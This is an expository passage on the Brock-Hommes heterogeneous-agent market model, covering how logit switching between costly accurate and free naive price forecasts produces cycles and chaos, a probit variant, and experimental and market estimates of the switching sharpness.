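Farmers often face this kind of delay, because they must decide how much to plant before they know the price at harvest. Brock and Hommes used such a market in 1997 to show how logit choice can produce chaos. *Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Hommes, 2005) presents the model in detail.

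Consumers demand a − dp_t units at price p_t. A producer who expects price p supplies sp units, which maximises profit if producing q units costs q²/(2s). Producers choose between two forecasts. The accurate forecast always equals the coming price but costs C per period, because it requires knowing the market and what all the other producers will do. The naive forecast is the last price and is free.

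Let n_t be the share of producers who choose the accurate forecast after seeing the price in period t. Setting demand equal to supply gives the next price. It is simplest to write this in terms of x_t, the difference between the price and its steady value a/(d + s):

x_t = −[(1 − n_{t−1})s / (d + n_{t−1}s)] x_{t−1}.

The minus sign is there because naive producers respond to a high price by growing too much, which makes the next price low. If everybody is naive, the bracket equals s/d, so each swing is larger than the last when s is greater than d. If everybody has the accurate forecast, the bracket is zero and the price goes straight to its steady value.

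After the sale, producers compare profits. A producer with the accurate forecast earns sp_t²/2 before paying for it. A naive producer has supplied sp_{t−1} units and earns sp_{t−1}p_t − sp_{t−1}²/2. The difference is (s/2)(p_t − p_{t−1})², so it grows with the square of the naive forecast's error. Subtracting the cost C gives the utility gap, and the logit formula gives the new share:

n_t = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[(s/2)(x_t − x_{t−1})² − C])).

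These shares determine the next price, and the process repeats. Because the population is large, nothing in the two equations is random.

The next table shows the market over time at β = 5, with Hommes's values d = 0.5, s = 1.35 and C = 1. At the start, the price is slightly above its steady value and nearly everybody is naive.

| Period | Price minus steady value | Extra profit from accurate forecast, before cost | Share who choose it next |
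|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | | 0.7% |
| 1 | −0.26 | 0.09 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 12% |
| 3 | −1.22 | 2.44 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.0007 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 5 | −0.0004 | 0.00 | 0.7% |

In the first periods, the naive forecast is nearly right, so few producers pay for a better one, and the price swings grow. By period 3, the naive forecast's errors cost more than the accurate forecast, so almost all producers buy it, which brings the price back to its steady value. The accurate forecast is then no longer worth buying, so producers return to the naive one and the swings slowly build again. Hommes describes the naive producers as free riders on the stability that others pay for.

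The market can stay stable only if enough producers buy the forecast when prices are steady, even though it isn't worth the money then. The share who buy it is 1/(1 + exp(βC)), which falls as the sharpness β rises. With Hommes's values, at least 31.5 per cent must buy it to keep small swings from growing, and the share drops below this at β ≈ 0.78 (Hommes gives about 0.77).

Just above the threshold, the price alternates between two values, one above the steady value and one below it by the same amount. That amount is 0.29 at β = 1 and 0.48 at β = 2. This two-period cycle becomes unstable at about β = 2.4, and the price pattern changes further as β rises. By β = 5 the market is chaotic, so the price never settles into a repeating pattern and two markets that start almost identically soon diverge. Brock and Hommes proved that chaos of this kind occurs over a substantial set of values of β,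 not just at isolated points.

The market is stable at any β if s is less than d, because even naive producers do not enlarge the swings. It is also stable if the accurate forecast is free, because at least half the producers then always use it.

When choice is perfectly sharp (β is infinite), the chaos disappears. The swings grow until the naive forecast misses by more than √(2C/s), which is 1.22 here. Everyone then buys the accurate forecast, and the price moves exactly to its steady value and stays there. But a small random shock each period is enough to restart the swings, so in practice the market would still alternate between calm and turbulence.

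The accurate forecast in the model is unrealistically good, but Hommes reports similar results when it is replaced by an expectation that the price will return to its steady value, and the other forecasters adjust their forecasts gradually. He and Brock also applied the idea to shares. In their model, some traders expect prices to return to the value justified by dividends, and others follow trends.

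### The same market with normal noise

Galanis, Kollias and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Heterogeneous Dynamic Heuristic Selection*, chose the scale that brings the two-option logit and probit curves closest together, with a maximum gap of 0.95 percentage points. They then replaced the logit formula in Brock and Hommes's market model with the probit.

The general sequence was the same in both markets. The steady price became unstable at β ≈ 0.48 under probit and 0.47 under logit, and both markets were chaotic at high β. (One unit of β here corresponds to about 1.7 in Hommes's version.) But the probit market had an additional range of chaos just after the two-period cycle became unstable. At β = 1.7, the logit price repeated every four periods, while the probit price fluctuated irregularly. At higher β, the probit market became regular again, then returned to chaos at about the same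 point as the logit market became chaotic.

No realistic dataset could distinguish between two choice curves that differ by less than one percentage point. We can therefore be fairly confident that sharper switching can destabilise this market, but not that prices will be regular or chaotic at a particular β.

The difference between the models is easier to detect with more options. Galanis and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Anufriev, Bao and Tuinstra in which people repeatedly chose between investment funds. Their probit model allowed the noise to be correlated across funds, so it did not impose IIA. The table gives the log-likelihoods.

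| Dataset | Logit | Probit with correlated noise | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three funds, stock market returns | −155.9 | −149.7 | 2 |
| Three funds, simulated returns | −654.3 | −653.5 | 2 |
| Four funds, stock market returns | −418.6 | −351.7 | 5 |
| Four funds, simulated returns | −387.2 | −281.6 | 5 |

The improvement with four funds is far larger than five extra parameters would produce by chance. With three funds, it is modest in one dataset and negligible in the other. Most of the gain probably comes from the correlations rather than the normal shape of the noise. Galanis and colleagues acknowledge that a mixed logit could also overcome the limits of the plain formula.

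### Estimates of sharpness from the laboratory and from markets

Whether a real market is calm or chaotic in these models depends on β, so economists have tried to measure it. Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra (2018), in *A laboratory experiment on the heuristic switching model*, built a simplified version of Brock and Hommes's market for students in Sydney. Groups of ten chose between options A and B for 40 rounds. A hidden number x, which stands for the distance of the price from its steady value, followed the rule

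x_t = 2.1 × (share choosing B) × x_{t−1} + a small random shock.

Option B therefore made x grow whenever more than about 48 per cent chose it. Option A earned x² − C more than B, so it was the better choice only when x was far from zero. The students saw the past profits of both options but neither x nor the rule behind it. Each student played one block of rounds with C = 0.1 and another with C = 8.

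With β = 5, the model predicts a fairly steady x at the low cost and endless bubbles and crashes at the high cost. The low-cost groups behaved roughly as predicted. In the first half of the high-cost blocks, x rose over several rounds and then collapsed, two or three times in every group. In the second half, this pattern disappeared and x fluctuated irregularly around a positive value.

The estimated β was 5.71 for the low-cost blocks and 0.12 for the high-cost blocks. Estimates for individual groups ranged from 2.4 to 11.4 in the low-cost blocks and from 0.08 to 0.17 in the high-cost blocks. Two longer high-cost sessions with 33 students each gave 0.15 and 0.16. Anufriev and colleagues conclude that people respond less to past profits when these are volatile and therefore a poor guide to the future. If so, the model's usual assumption of a fixed β overstates how long bubbles and crashes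 last, because people who live through them become less responsive, which calms the market.

But the size of the payoffs could explain much of the difference. Anufriev and colleagues consider this possibility but point out that the average profit gap was about the same in both kinds of block. The gaps varied much more in the high-cost blocks, though. A rough calculation from the reported values of x puts their standard deviation at about 7 there and about 0.13 in the low-cost blocks. Multiplying each by the β for its block gives roughly 0.8 in both cases. The students may therefore have responded about equally to a gap that was large for their own block, which would fit the evidence from games that noise grows with the stakes.

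The longer sessions suggest that some of the change in behaviour was real. In those sessions, the standard deviation of the profit gap fell from about 5 in the first 20 rounds to 3 in the last 20. The estimate of β also fell as later rounds were added, whereas it should have risen if people simply judged gaps relative to their usual size.

Estimates from real markets are even harder to interpret, because researchers must usually estimate the forecasting rules and β together. Anufriev and colleagues cite a study of mutual funds by Goldbaum and Mizrach in which the estimate of β was 0.9, 1.9 or 6.53, depending on how risk-averse investors were assumed to be. Cornea-Madeira, Hommes and Massaro used American macroeconomic data and obtained values between 1.99 and 9.26, depending on the assumed forecasting rule. Several other studies, including one of American share prices by Boswijk, Hommes and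 Manzan, could not show that β differed from zero.

These numbers cannot be compared directly with the farmers' market threshold of 0.78, because the unit of β depends on how each study measures performance. Ter Ellen, Hommes and Zwinkels modelled traders as responding to relative instead of absolute profit differences, which makes estimates comparable across assets such as metals, property and foreign exchange. The estimates still differed between markets.
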